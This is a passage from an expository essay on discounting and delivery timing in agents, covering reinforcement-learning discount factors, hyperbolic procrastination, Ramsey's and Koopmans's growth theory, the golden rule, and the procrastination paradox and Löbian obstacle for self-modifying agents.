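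This works because the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the first $n$ steps are worth at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ in total. That limit shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the agent does, so every plan is equalizing. The 100-unit fund has no such bound, and at a 3% discount rate it grows faster than discounting reduces its value.

An agent that discounts geometrically neglects anything far beyond its effective horizon. Denis gives the example of an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward per step or walk to a place that pays far more. Suppose the rewards are 0.01 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Denis describes as typical and seldom justified, the agent will walk at most 43 steps. If the better place is 1,000 steps away, the agent will go only if its discount factor is above 0.9954. A designer who does not know the distance in advance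 is unlikely to choose a high enough discount factor.

The right horizon also depends on the task. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents on three grid-world tasks with ten discount factors. They measured the horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives somewhat larger numbers than Hutter's measure. Agents gathering 40 scattered items did best with horizons of 16 or 32 steps. Horizons from 32 to 512 worked well for reaching a distant goal past lava, and 128 was best for a task with a large prize that vanished after a time limit. They propose an agent that keeps several value estimates with different discount factors and learns how much weight to give each. It collected 36 to 40 of the 40 available points in each task, although in five runs of the last task it favoured discount factors that had done worse on their own.

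Lengthening an agent's planning horizon can change its choice and then change it back. In another of Samiei and colleagues' examples, the agent can take 10 units at once, or get nothing at first, then gain 50, then lose 50. Very short-sighted and very far-sighted agents both take the 10. Agents with a discount factor between about 0.28 and 0.72 choose the 50, because they discount the loss, which comes one step later, enough to make the gain worthwhile.

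Engineers may choose the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines when an agent delivers, for reasons unrelated to the principal, such as keeping training stable. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable when the horizon is long, so researchers had begun to tune $\gamma$, which changes the task the agent is solving.

Even slight discounting is useful when the agent gains nothing by waiting. With the button that always delivers 1 unit, any $\gamma$ below 1 makes the agent press immediately. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) applied this effect to language models that write out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma$ for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. On a set of school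 problems, one model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave answers that were 22% shorter (170 tokens instead of 218), while its accuracy stayed at 91%.

They also prove that, when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the chance of success and only then minimises the time taken. Heavier discounting reverses those priorities. At a $\gamma$ below 0.9, an agent prefers a 90% chance of success now to certain success one step later. In their experiments, smaller values of $\gamma$ reduced accuracy.

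### Farsightedness that grows with age

A reward's weight can depend on the time step itself instead of the delay. Under power discounting, a reward at step $t$ of the agent's life has a weight of roughly $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. Hutter considers the convenient case of weights $1/(t(t+1))$. The weights from step $k$ onwards add up to $1/k$, and half of that total falls within the next $k$ steps, so an agent of age $k$ has an effective horizon of $k$ steps. Hutter finds this appealing because it avoids choosing a fixed timescale and because people of a given age seem to plan about that many years ahead.

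The agent keeps to its plans because the weight it gives each date never changes. It also delivers in Hutter's single-reward example, but very early. It switches at step 2 for a reward of 1/2, because a new agent's planning horizon barely extends past the next step. If the same choice first arose when the agent was 1,000 steps old, it would wait 23 steps and collect 0.96. Restarting an agent shortens its horizon again unless its step count carries over.

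Old agents have the opposite problem when rewards can grow without limit. With these weights, the discount rate at age $t$ is about $2/t$. If the agent counts its age in years, the rate drops below the fund's 5% growth at around age 40. From then on, each later delivery date is better than the last, as happened when the hazard rate was uncertain. Even in its first year, the agent would rather deliver the 100-unit fund three centuries later than immediately.

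### Always tomorrow

Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter cite this reversal as an effect of inconsistent discounting. Economists often model it with a hyperbolic discount, which gives a reward $n$ steps away a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa n},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less patience. With a $\kappa$ of 0.2 per day, the two distant sums are worth 14.3 and 15.3, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later they are worth 100 and 91.7, and the person takes the $100.

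An agent with present bias favors today over tomorrow more strongly than it favors tomorrow over the day after. This brings delivery forward if the benefit is immediate. It postpones delivery if the agent must first do unrewarded work or give up a small reward, because that sacrifice always looks more acceptable tomorrow.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs in a web browser. At every step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000, which it received on the sixth such move in a row. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000. The agent was given these rules and planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

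With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or lower, pursued the large one when $\gamma$ was 0.6 or higher, and followed its plan in both cases. With hyperbolic discounting and a $\kappa$ of 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never set off. The paper describes this agent as "eternally procrastinating". With power discounting, it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and then settled on the large reward, for a total of 15,412.

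Lamont and colleagues present these results as agreeing with theory, but the discount formulas alone do not produce them. Calculated exactly, the large reward was worth about 164 to the power-discounting agent at the first step, against 10 for a run of small ones, so the agent should have gone for it immediately. At a $\kappa$ of 1.8, setting off immediately was worth 100, compared with 89 for setting off one step later. The reported effect of $\kappa$ is also the reverse of what the formula implies, with patient behaviour above 1.8 and impatient behaviour below it. The approximate planner probably undervalued a reward that required six correct moves in a row. The experiments illustrate each pattern well but are poor evidence for when it occurs.

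Hyperbolic discounting can cause the same procrastination without any planning error. If $\kappa$ is 10 and the agent still looks ten steps ahead, setting off now is worth 19.6, setting off after one more small reward is worth 20.4, and setting off after two is worth 18.4. The agent's best plan at every step is therefore to set off at the next one.

More recent work has looked for such preferences in language models, whose designers did not choose a discount function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a hyperbolic curve much more closely than a geometric one, and the hyperbolic fit was generally better for larger models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted three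 to eight times less steeply than people. Step-by-step reasoning increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters but made one with 8 billion more patient. These results come from questions about hypothetical money, and a model might behave differently with a real fund.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Even when the money had to arrive within one to five years, the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, a more worrying result for a principal with a deadline. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the sum, so patience or impatience had little to do with it. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases.

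## How much to save in Ramsey's growth theory

Designers of learning agents discount mainly to keep the sum of rewards over an endless future finite. Economists faced the same kind of sum when they asked how much a nation should invest for people not yet born. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the paper that started the subject, Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and he mostly did without discounting. His planner is the agent, the nation's present and future people are the principal, consumption is delivery and saving is investment.

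Ramsey simplified heavily. He assumed that the community lives for ever, that its population and tastes never change, and that its benefits at different dates can be added together. He also assumed that no later generation selfishly consumes what earlier ones saved. He left out wars and earthquakes that could destroy the community's capital, and considered this his most serious omission.

### Whether later benefits should count for less

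Ramsey also gave a benefit the same weight no matter when it arrives. Discounting later enjoyments, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, cite other economists with similar views. Arthur Pigou thought discounting showed a defect in our "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity". Robert Solow held that society should act as if its discount rate were zero. The worry is partly practical, because even very large damages far in the future "discount back to peanuts", as Solow put it. At 3% a year, a loss 200 years away counts for about a four-hundredth of the same loss today.

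Koopmans's *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965) describes a school of thought, represented by Peter Bauer, that accepts whatever balance between generations results from the savings decisions of living people. A planner who overrides those decisions to increase saving makes people give up more than they chose to. But the unborn have no say in those decisions, and discounting gives less weight to the benefits they would receive.

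Ramsey's moral objection applies to discounting benefits, not money. Anyone who can lend at 5% should be equally pleased with £1 now and £1.05 next year, whatever they think of future people. The objection also doesn't apply to discounting for the hazard rate. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, which Cai and Nitta quote, rejects discounting people's welfare because they live later, but makes an exception for uncertainty about whether they will exist. An agent that agrees with Ramsey can still use a discount rate of 1% if there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be left to benefit.

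When Ramsey did allow discounting, he insisted on a constant rate. He pointed out that if the rate were higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would weigh benefits in 2000 against benefits in 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Strotz analysed this inconsistency in 1955. Ramsey also worked out that if the discount rate exceeds the return on capital, the community uses up its capital, borrows as much as it can, and ends up with just enough to stay alive after paying the interest. Using a high discount rate to make a planner deliver benefits is therefore dangerous.

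### Bliss and the saving rule

Ramsey assumed that the benefit an economy can provide in a year has a ceiling, which he called bliss. This assumption let him compare endless plans without discounting. A community might reach bliss in a finite time, because further capital no longer raises its income or because people have no use for more income, or it might keep approaching bliss without ever reaching it. He dismissed the possibility of unlimited enjoyment because he thought economic causes alone could never supply it.

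Instead of maximising the total benefit, the community then minimises its total shortfall from bliss,

$$\int_0^\infty \left[B - U(x_t)\right] dt,$$

where $B$ is the yearly benefit at bliss and $U(x_t)$ is the benefit from consuming $x_t$. A plan that never approaches bliss has an infinite shortfall, so it loses to any plan that gets there quickly enough. The solution is a short rule. In every year, the amount saved times the benefit of consuming one more unit should equal the current shortfall, $B - U(x)$.

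John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey how to get this rule without calculus. Suppose the community should save £300 this year but saves £299 instead. It will reach the position it would have been in 1/300 of a year late, or about 29 hours, and everything afterwards, including bliss, will be delayed by the same amount. The community therefore has 29 more hours at its present level and 29 fewer at bliss. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the benefit of spending the extra pound.

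To illustrate the rule, Ramsey assigned benefits to family incomes: 2 for £150 a year, 3 for £200, 4 for £300, 5 for £500, 6 for £1,000, 7 for £2,000, and 8 (bliss) for £5,000. A family with £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. Living on £200 leaves it 8 − 3 = 5 short of bliss, and an extra pound at that level adds a benefit of about 1/60, so saving £300 satisfies the rule because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this 60% saving rate was far above anything people would normally suggest.

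His method of approximation gives the rest of the path.

| Income | Consumed | Saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £200 | £300 | 60% |
| £780 | £300 | £480 | 62% |
| £1,224 | £500 | £724 | 59% |
| £2,200 | £1,000 | £1,200 | 55% |
| £3,200 | £2,000 | £1,200 | 38% |
| £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 | 0% |

Even with no impatience, the family consumes something every year, consumes more as it gets richer, and stops saving when it reaches bliss. The button that delivers $1 - 1/2^t$ units also has a ceiling on its benefit, but there is no best time to press it. Waiting has a downside for the family because its shortfall builds up in every year below bliss, whereas the button's objective counts only the final delivery.

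Ramsey was most surprised that the rate of interest, unless it is zero, has no effect on how much a community should save out of a given income. The rate doesn't appear in Keynes's argument either. Lifespan matters more. An individual with a limited time to live saves less than a community that lasts forever. If that time is long enough, the individual saves at first and spends later, in a phase Ramsey called "splashing".

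### Comparing endless plans by overtaking

Ramsey's method needs a known ceiling. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed an alternative in 1965, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. If plan $a$ delivers benefits $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and plan $b$ delivers $b_1, b_2, \dots$, then $a$ overtakes $b$ if there is some date $T_0$ such that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - b_t) > 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge T_0.$$

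Suppose one plan delivers a benefit of 1 every year, and another delivers nothing for ten years, then 2 every year. Both totals are infinite. The running totals are equal at year 20, and the second plan's is larger from then on, so the second plan ranks higher.

The criterion can't rank some pairs of plans. If one plan delivers 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another delivers 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, the first has the higher total after every odd year and the second after every even one, so neither overtakes the other. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, notes that Ramsey's method also leaves some plans unranked. This matters little in one important case, a growing population whose welfare the planner counts per head. Koopmans proved that in this case any plan the objective can't rank is infinitely worse than any plan it can.

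The criterion gives no best time to press a button whose benefit grows forever, because each later time overtakes the one before. It also sets no limit on how long the principal must wait before the better plan pulls ahead.

### Patience with a constant return

Constant returns are the hardest test for a patient agent, because good investments never run out. Suppose capital always earns a return $r$, as the 100-unit fund does at 5%, and the discount rate is $\rho$. The curvature $\theta$ measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit falls as payments grow. When the yearly payment doubles, that benefit is divided by $2^\theta$, so it falls to a half of its previous value if $\theta$ is 1, a quarter if $\theta$ is 2, and about 71% if $\theta$ is 0.5. The total benefit of a payment $c$ is $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, or the logarithm of $c$ when $\theta$ is 1.

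Consider a unit that the agent could deliver now or a little later. Waiting makes it grow at rate $r$. Discounting lowers its weight at rate $\rho$, and if payments are growing at rate $g$, diminishing benefit lowers its value at rate $\theta g$. Under the best plan, the agent gains nothing by moving a unit in either direction, so

$$r = \rho + \theta g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g = \frac{r-\rho}{\theta}.$$

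The fund must grow at the same rate as the payments. If it grew more slowly it would run out, and if it grew faster some of it would never reach the principal. An agent that delivers a share $m$ of the fund each year leaves it growing at $r - m$. Setting this equal to $g$ gives

$$m = \frac{\rho - (1-\theta)r}{\theta}.$$

Ramsey solved the same case for $\theta$ above 1. With no discounting, the community saves $1/\theta$ of its income from capital, whatever the return.

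At a return of 5%, the yearly share delivered is as follows.

| Curvature | No discounting | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no best plan | no best plan | 1% |
| 1 | no best plan | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 4% | 4.5% |

The agent with a curvature of 2 and no discounting is as patient as an agent can be without preferring later benefits to earlier ones. It still starts delivering at once, paying out half of the 5% that the fund earns. The arithmetic is easy to check, because the benefit of a payment $c$ is then $-1/c$ and bliss is zero. For a fund of 100 units, delivering a constant share $m$ gives a total shortfall of

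$$\frac{1}{100\,m\,(0.05-m)}.$$

This comes to 25 at a share of 1%, 16 at 2.5% and 25 again at 4%. At 0.1% it is about 204, and it grows without limit as the share falls towards zero. Even for an agent with no impatience, waiting too long is as bad a mistake as spending too fast.

With a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of 1%, the formula gives a share of −3%, which no agent can deliver. Payments would ideally grow by 8% a year, but the fund grows by only 5% even if the agent pays out nothing. Payments that started at 0.01 units and grew by 8% a year would empty the fund in about 190 years, and starting lower would only delay this. Constant shares don't solve the problem, because a smaller share eventually overtakes any small one. Delivering 0.5% a year overtakes delivering 1% after about 205 years, and 0.25% overtakes 0.5% later still, but a share of zero delivers nothing.

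A best plan exists only if

$$\rho > (1-\theta)r.$$

Patience alone therefore doesn't make an agent postpone delivery forever. The added benefit from larger payments must also shrink too slowly to offset the return on investment. If curvature is above 1, the benefit of ever larger payments approaches a ceiling, which Ramsey called bliss, and a best plan exists at any discount rate of zero or higher. If curvature is 1 or less, benefits grow without limit, and an agent that doesn't discount has no best plan. Ramsey didn't need a discount rate because he assumed that enjoyment has a limit.

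Some arguments for impatience overlook this. According to the economist Pavel Potužák, Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey argued in 1981 that people without time preference would forever put off spending any of their income, because compound interest can increase later consumption without limit. With a constant return, this conclusion holds when the curvature is 1 but not when it is 2.

The discount rate needed to prevent endless postponement can be high. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a 1963 Vatican conference, Malinvaud studied an economy with a fixed ratio of capital to output. Using a type of utility function that other economists then used, he found that a best plan existed only if the discount rate was above a positive minimum, perhaps 10% a year. The formula gives the same threshold for a return of 20% and a curvature of 0.5. Malinvaud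 concluded that planners must either take account of the falling return on capital or discount the future heavily.

A limit on growth has a similar effect to a falling return. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) combines a constant return with limited resources. A highly patient planner in this model puts investment first until capital reaches its maximum in a finite time, then keeps consumption steady forever.

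The formula's best plan can also be of little use to the principal. At a curvature of 1.1 with no discounting, the agent delivers about 0.45% of the fund a year, so a principal with 100 units invested receives less than half a unit in the first year. Since nobody can measure curvature to the nearest tenth, an agent with no discount rate could justify delivering very different amounts.

### The golden rule and over-saving

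When the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, we can show without knowing the discount rate or the curvature that some plans save too much. Suppose a community sows $x$ units of grain each year, harvests $20\sqrt{x}$, and eats whatever it doesn't sow again.

| Sown each year | Harvest | Eaten each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |

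The community can eat the most, year after year, if it sows 100 units. In *The golden rule of accumulation*, Phelps (1961) called this the golden rule, which is to hold the amount of capital that gives the highest consumption a community can sustain forever. If the community sows 400 units, its grain store is four times as large, but there is nothing to eat.

A community that sows 225 units can make everyone better off by cutting back to 100. It then eats 125 more units this year and 25 more in every later year. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* for Phelps's 2006 award in economics mentions the finding that all generations may gain from a change in the savings rate.

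Under the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, a plan is wasteful if, from some date on, its capital always exceeds the golden-rule level by at least some fixed amount. "Wasteful" means that another plan from the same start gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. The proof constructs such a plan by having people consume that fixed amount of capital once and keeping the stock lower by the same amount for ever. Consumption is never lower afterwards, because above the golden rule a smaller stock leaves at least as much to consume. *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012) reports that Phelps conjectured this general result in 1962, Koopmans proved it, and Phelps published it in 1965.

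A principal could use this test on an agent without settling any dispute about future people, but it catches only some failures. It rejects a plan that accumulates everything forever but passes one that consumes everything in the first year, since any other plan would give less in that year. It also doesn't determine how much to save below the golden rule. With a constant return, more capital always supports more consumption, so there is no golden-rule level, and an agent that delivered 0.001% of the 100-unit fund each year would pass the test.

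The theorem also assumes diminishing returns throughout. Mitra and Ray object that real production usually requires a minimum scale of operation, so returns can rise again once an enterprise is large enough. They prove that the theorem holds only if output net of capital never rises, even slightly, between the lowest golden-rule level and the largest capital stock the economy can sustain.

The proof uses a cycle in which capital stays just above the golden rule for a while, climbs to the stretch where returns rise again, stays there for a while, then drops back and repeats. Capital always exceeds the golden rule by at least some fixed amount, yet no other plan would make someone better off and nobody worse off. A rival plan would have to run the same cycle with slightly less capital. In the high stretch, less capital leaves less to consume, so the rival has to cut its capital further to match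 the original plan's consumption. Its shortfall grows with each cycle until its capital runs out. A large capital stock therefore does not prove waste if the agent's investments need a minimum size to work.

In *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Ray finds a further exception for planners who discount the future. For any discount factor above about 0.755 per period, he constructs an economy in which the best plan stays above the golden rule forever. In one version, people consume 1.85 units every second period and nothing in between, an average of 0.93, although they could have 0.96 every period. They prefer the cycle because consumption much below 1.85 is almost worthless to them, like a medicine that works only at the full dose. When each extra unit of consumption adds less benefit than the last, Ray's results rule this out, because the best plan then settles to a steady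 level no higher than the lowest golden rule.

### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Koopmans extended Ramsey's problem to a population that grows forever at a constant rate. He replaced Ramsey's bliss with consumption per head on the golden-rule path, which he thought was easier to imagine. With a growing population, the golden-rule level of capital is the one at which the return on capital equals the rate of population growth, since each new person needs as much capital as everyone else.

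The answer depends on what the planner counts. If the objective adds up welfare per head at each date, Koopmans found that zero is the lowest discount rate for which a best plan exists, so the planner can treat all dates equally but can't favour later ones. Because more people live at later dates, treating dates equally gives each of those people less weight. If the planner also multiplies welfare per head by the size of the population, no best plan exists, since the planner can always do better by further delaying when people enjoy the benefits of the first sacrifice.

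To see why, suppose the economy is on the golden-rule path and the population grows at 2% a year. People today each save one small extra unit of capital, and later generations maintain the extra amount per head. They give up almost no consumption to do this, because at the golden rule the return on the extra unit is just enough to provide the same for newcomers. At some later date, everyone alive consumes their extra unit. After 50 years, 2.7 people benefit for each person who made the original sacrifice; after 100 years, 7.4 do, and after 200 years, almost 55. Whatever date the planner chooses, a later one is therefore better. Malinvaud described the same manoeuvre for a planner with a negative discount rate, which is equivalent because weighting welfare per head by a population that grows at 2% is like discounting it at −2%.

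This is the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Koopmans made the argument in his 1965 paper, but Shiell traces the phrase to page 8 of an article Koopmans published in 1967. That article is very probably *Objectives, Constraints and Outcomes in Optimal Growth Models* (Koopmans 1966), which circulated as a discussion paper before it appeared in *Econometrica*.

Shiell reaches the result by a different route, starting with a world that ends at a known date. The population-weighted problem then has a best plan, in which the planner builds up capital, lets consumption rise throughout, and uses up the last of the capital on the final day. A later end date lowers consumption at the start, and in the limit everything is saved and nobody consumes anything, even though every finite plan uses up all its capital. Cai and Nitta prove that under two conditions the limit of such finite plans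 is the best endless plan by the overtaking criterion. The population-weighted problem shows that taking the limit without checking any conditions can lead to a plan that never delivers benefits.

Koopmans called his per-head result a "close escape for virtue". He thought the population-weighted result showed that the open-endedness of the future sets mathematical limits on "the autonomy of ethical thought". If the population grows at 2% a year, there is a best plan only if the planner discounts each person's welfare by at least 2% a year, a practice Ramsey had called indefensible. Someone alive in 100 years would then count for less than a seventh as much as someone alive today.

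One can equally blame the model's assumption that population grows at a constant rate forever, which no real population does. Koopmans traced the difficulty to that assumption, because Ramsey had found a fair solution for a population of constant size. But the assumption still matters for an agent if it is part of the agent's objective or forecast, even if it is false. An agent that gives every future person equal weight and predicts endless population growth has a reason to postpone heavy consumption at every date it considers.

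Shiell would change the objective instead, allowing only plans in which consumption never falls. This removes any reason to save up for a splurge, because consumption would have to fall afterwards. Under the best plan, consumption rises steadily to the golden-rule level, even with no discounting and equal weight for every person. He describes this as a contract in which early generations save and later ones agree to take no more than the golden rule provides. The drawback is that the objective would rule out a one-off gain for a later generation even if nobody else lost anything by it.

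### Capital that nobody ever uses

A plan can satisfy the growth condition $r = \rho + \theta g$ at every date and still never pay out part of the fund. For the earlier 100-unit fund, with a curvature of 2 and no discounting, the best plan starts by paying 2.5 units a year and raises the payment by 2.5% annually. If the agent instead starts at 2 units and raises the payment at the same rate, the payments need only 80 units of capital. The other 20 compound at 5%, reaching about 2,970 units after a century, and the principal never receives any of them. Moving a unit from one date to another would bring no gain, so an agent that checked only such moves would find nothing wrong.

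For a plan with a final day, the remedy is to leave nothing over at the end. Cai and Nitta explain why this doesn't carry over to endless plans: there is no day after infinity, and a rule that capital must shrink to zero would be wrong, because people go on needing capital. Economists instead use the transversality condition. It requires the remaining fund, valued at the discounted benefit of delivering one more unit, to shrink to zero:

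$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{-\rho t}\,u'(c_t)\,W_t = 0.$$

Here $W_t$ is the fund at time $t$ and $u'(c_t)$ is the benefit of one more unit on top of the payment $c_t$. Under the best plan, the value in this condition starts at 16 and falls by 2.5% a year. For the agent that starts with 2 units, it settles at 5, the value of the capital that nobody will ever use. The condition detects value that remains promised for ever in saving plans, much as the equalizing test does in gambling.

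Economists have often been careless with the transversality condition. Spear and Young, in *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, report that Malinvaud found a counterexample to the first version of Koopmans's Vatican paper, and that the published version treats the condition differently. They also quote a 1998 interview with David Cass, who developed a similar growth model in the 1960s. Cass said that people assume every best plan must satisfy the condition, and that this is "dead wrong" when there is no discounting, with Ramsey's problem as the counterexample.

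This can happen in the grain community. With no discounting, its best plan is to sow 100 units and eat 100 every year. The value of the seed never shrinks, so the plan violates the condition, although none of the seed is idle. Eating the seed would provide one good year and no harvest afterwards. A principal who finds that a large part of the capital is never paid out therefore needs to know whether later payments depend on it. They depend on all of the community's seed, but not on the 20 spare units in the fund.

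## The procrastination paradox in agents that trust their successors

Ramsey assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. A fund that lasts for generations has many managers in succession, and each has to predict what the later ones will do. A mistaken prediction can keep the fund from delivering benefits even when every manager wants to deliver them and nobody gains by waiting.

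The simplest case has one button and an endless line of agents, who take turns at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent's utility is 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 if none of them does. There is no penalty for pressing, and all the agents reason in the same way.

Casper also uses the name "procrastination paradox" for rewards that keep growing, but here the reward doesn't grow. The first agent can get the highest possible utility by pressing immediately.

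Each agent follows a cautious-looking rule, which is to press unless it can prove that a later agent will. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe how such an agent talks itself out of pressing. For agent 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. If agent 1 doesn't press, agent 2 takes over and follows the same rule.
2. Agent 2 will therefore either press or have a proof that a later agent will press.
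3. If agent 2 presses, the button gets pressed.
4. If agent 2 has a proof that a later agent will press, a later agent will press, because whatever agent 2 proves is true.
5. Either way, the button gets pressed without agent 1.

So agent 1 waits. The same argument applies to every later agent, so they wait too. Nobody presses the button, and every agent gets 0.

Steps 1 to 3 and step 5 only spell out the rule and its consequences. The mistake is in step 4, although it looks like ordinary trust between competent managers. Agent 2's proof depends on agent 3's proof being correct, which depends on agent 4's, and so on, but none of the proofs depends on any agent actually pressing the button.

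The puzzle is older than this version. Halpern and Moses call it the procrastinator's paradox in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (2018), which first appeared in preliminary form in 1998. Their example is washing the dishes, which only has to happen eventually and so can always wait one more day.

### Why agents would need this trust

Step 4 is hard to give up because agents have another use for it. An AI system that can rewrite its own code has to judge whether the new version will serve its goals, and Fallenstein and Soares wanted it to judge by proof. Their agent has a default action and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, follows the suggestion if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default action.

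Now suppose the suggestion is to become a more capable agent of the same design. The agent can't go through everything the new version will do, since it would then hardly need the new version. An account of trust must therefore allow for successors whose actions the agent cannot predict, a requirement that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the Vingean principle. The agent can only reason in general terms that the new version will depart from its default only when it has a proof that doing so is no worse, and that whatever the new version proves is true, which is step 4 again.

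Logicians call a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, sound if everything it proves is true. The agent therefore needs to prove that its successor's theory is sound. If both use the same theory, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Write $\Box_T A$ for "theory $T$ proves $A$". For any theory that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T A \rightarrow A), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

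*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains this in terms of trust, saying that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. If a theory proved its own soundness for every statement, it would prove its soundness for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. Limiting the trust to claims about utility does not solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent would then prove that every action is at least as good as its default, so it could justify any action.

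*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that lacks this trust. The machine may act once it has established some statement, so it builds an assistant to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine knows that the assistant uses the same theory it does, but it still can't conclude from the report that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act, even though it knows how the check would turn out.

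### A press that never comes

Löb's theorem rules out a theory that proves its own soundness, but not an endless series of different theories, $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on, in which each proves the next one sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed such a series in 2013. None of its theories proves a contradiction, but they are all unsound, as Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

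No cleverer construction can avoid this. In a 2013 note on the paradox, Yudkowsky presented a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an endless series includes basic arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which all of a theory's axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains "numbers" larger than all of them.

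The button shows why the theorem holds. Give agent $n$ the theory $T_n$, and let it wait only if $T_n$ proves that a later agent will press. $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is sound, so agent $n$ can go through the five steps and arrive at a genuine proof that a later agent will press. It therefore waits. Since this is true of every agent, nobody presses, and every theory in the series has proved something false. (The argument assumes that the theories can describe the series they belong to, as they could for any series that a computer can generate.)

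$T_1$ is consistent even though it proves this falsehood. It proves that some agent after the first will press. It also proves that agent 2 won't press, since agent 2's proof can be written out and checked in finitely many steps, and it separately proves the same for agent 3, agent 4 and every later agent. These statements can't all be true of an ordinary line of agents. But a proof has finite length, so it can use only finitely many of them, and ruling out the first million agents still leaves room for a later one to press. In a nonstandard model, the agent who presses has one of the extra numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number.

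### Too much trust or too little

Fallenstein and Soares describe a dilemma for the designer. If an agent assumes as an axiom that successors with the same theory prove only truths, it can approve sensible rewrites of itself, but it never presses the button, and its theory is inconsistent. An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that its successor's theorems are true, so it can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this second problem the Löbian obstacle.

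The second agent does press the button. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and warn that a method for restoring trust must not bring the paradox back.

For a principal awaiting a delivery, an agent that trusts its successors too little seems better than one that trusts them too much, but that depends on the agent's default action. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a safe default for a real system. An agent with that default would press the button only if its suggesting component proposed it. The agent could easily prove that no other action is better, since pressing gives the maximum utility of 1, but nothing requires the component to propose pressing.

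### Probabilities instead of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox also affects, in almost the same form, a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to get around the Löbian obstacle. The problem therefore doesn't seem to come only from insisting on proof, even though Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Armstrong pointed out in 2013.

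Reflective oracles, which grew out of that system, give a simpler version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions because it can answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Suppose each agent asks the oracle about the agents after it. The agent must press if the probability that at least one of them will press is below 1, but it may do either if that probability is exactly 1.

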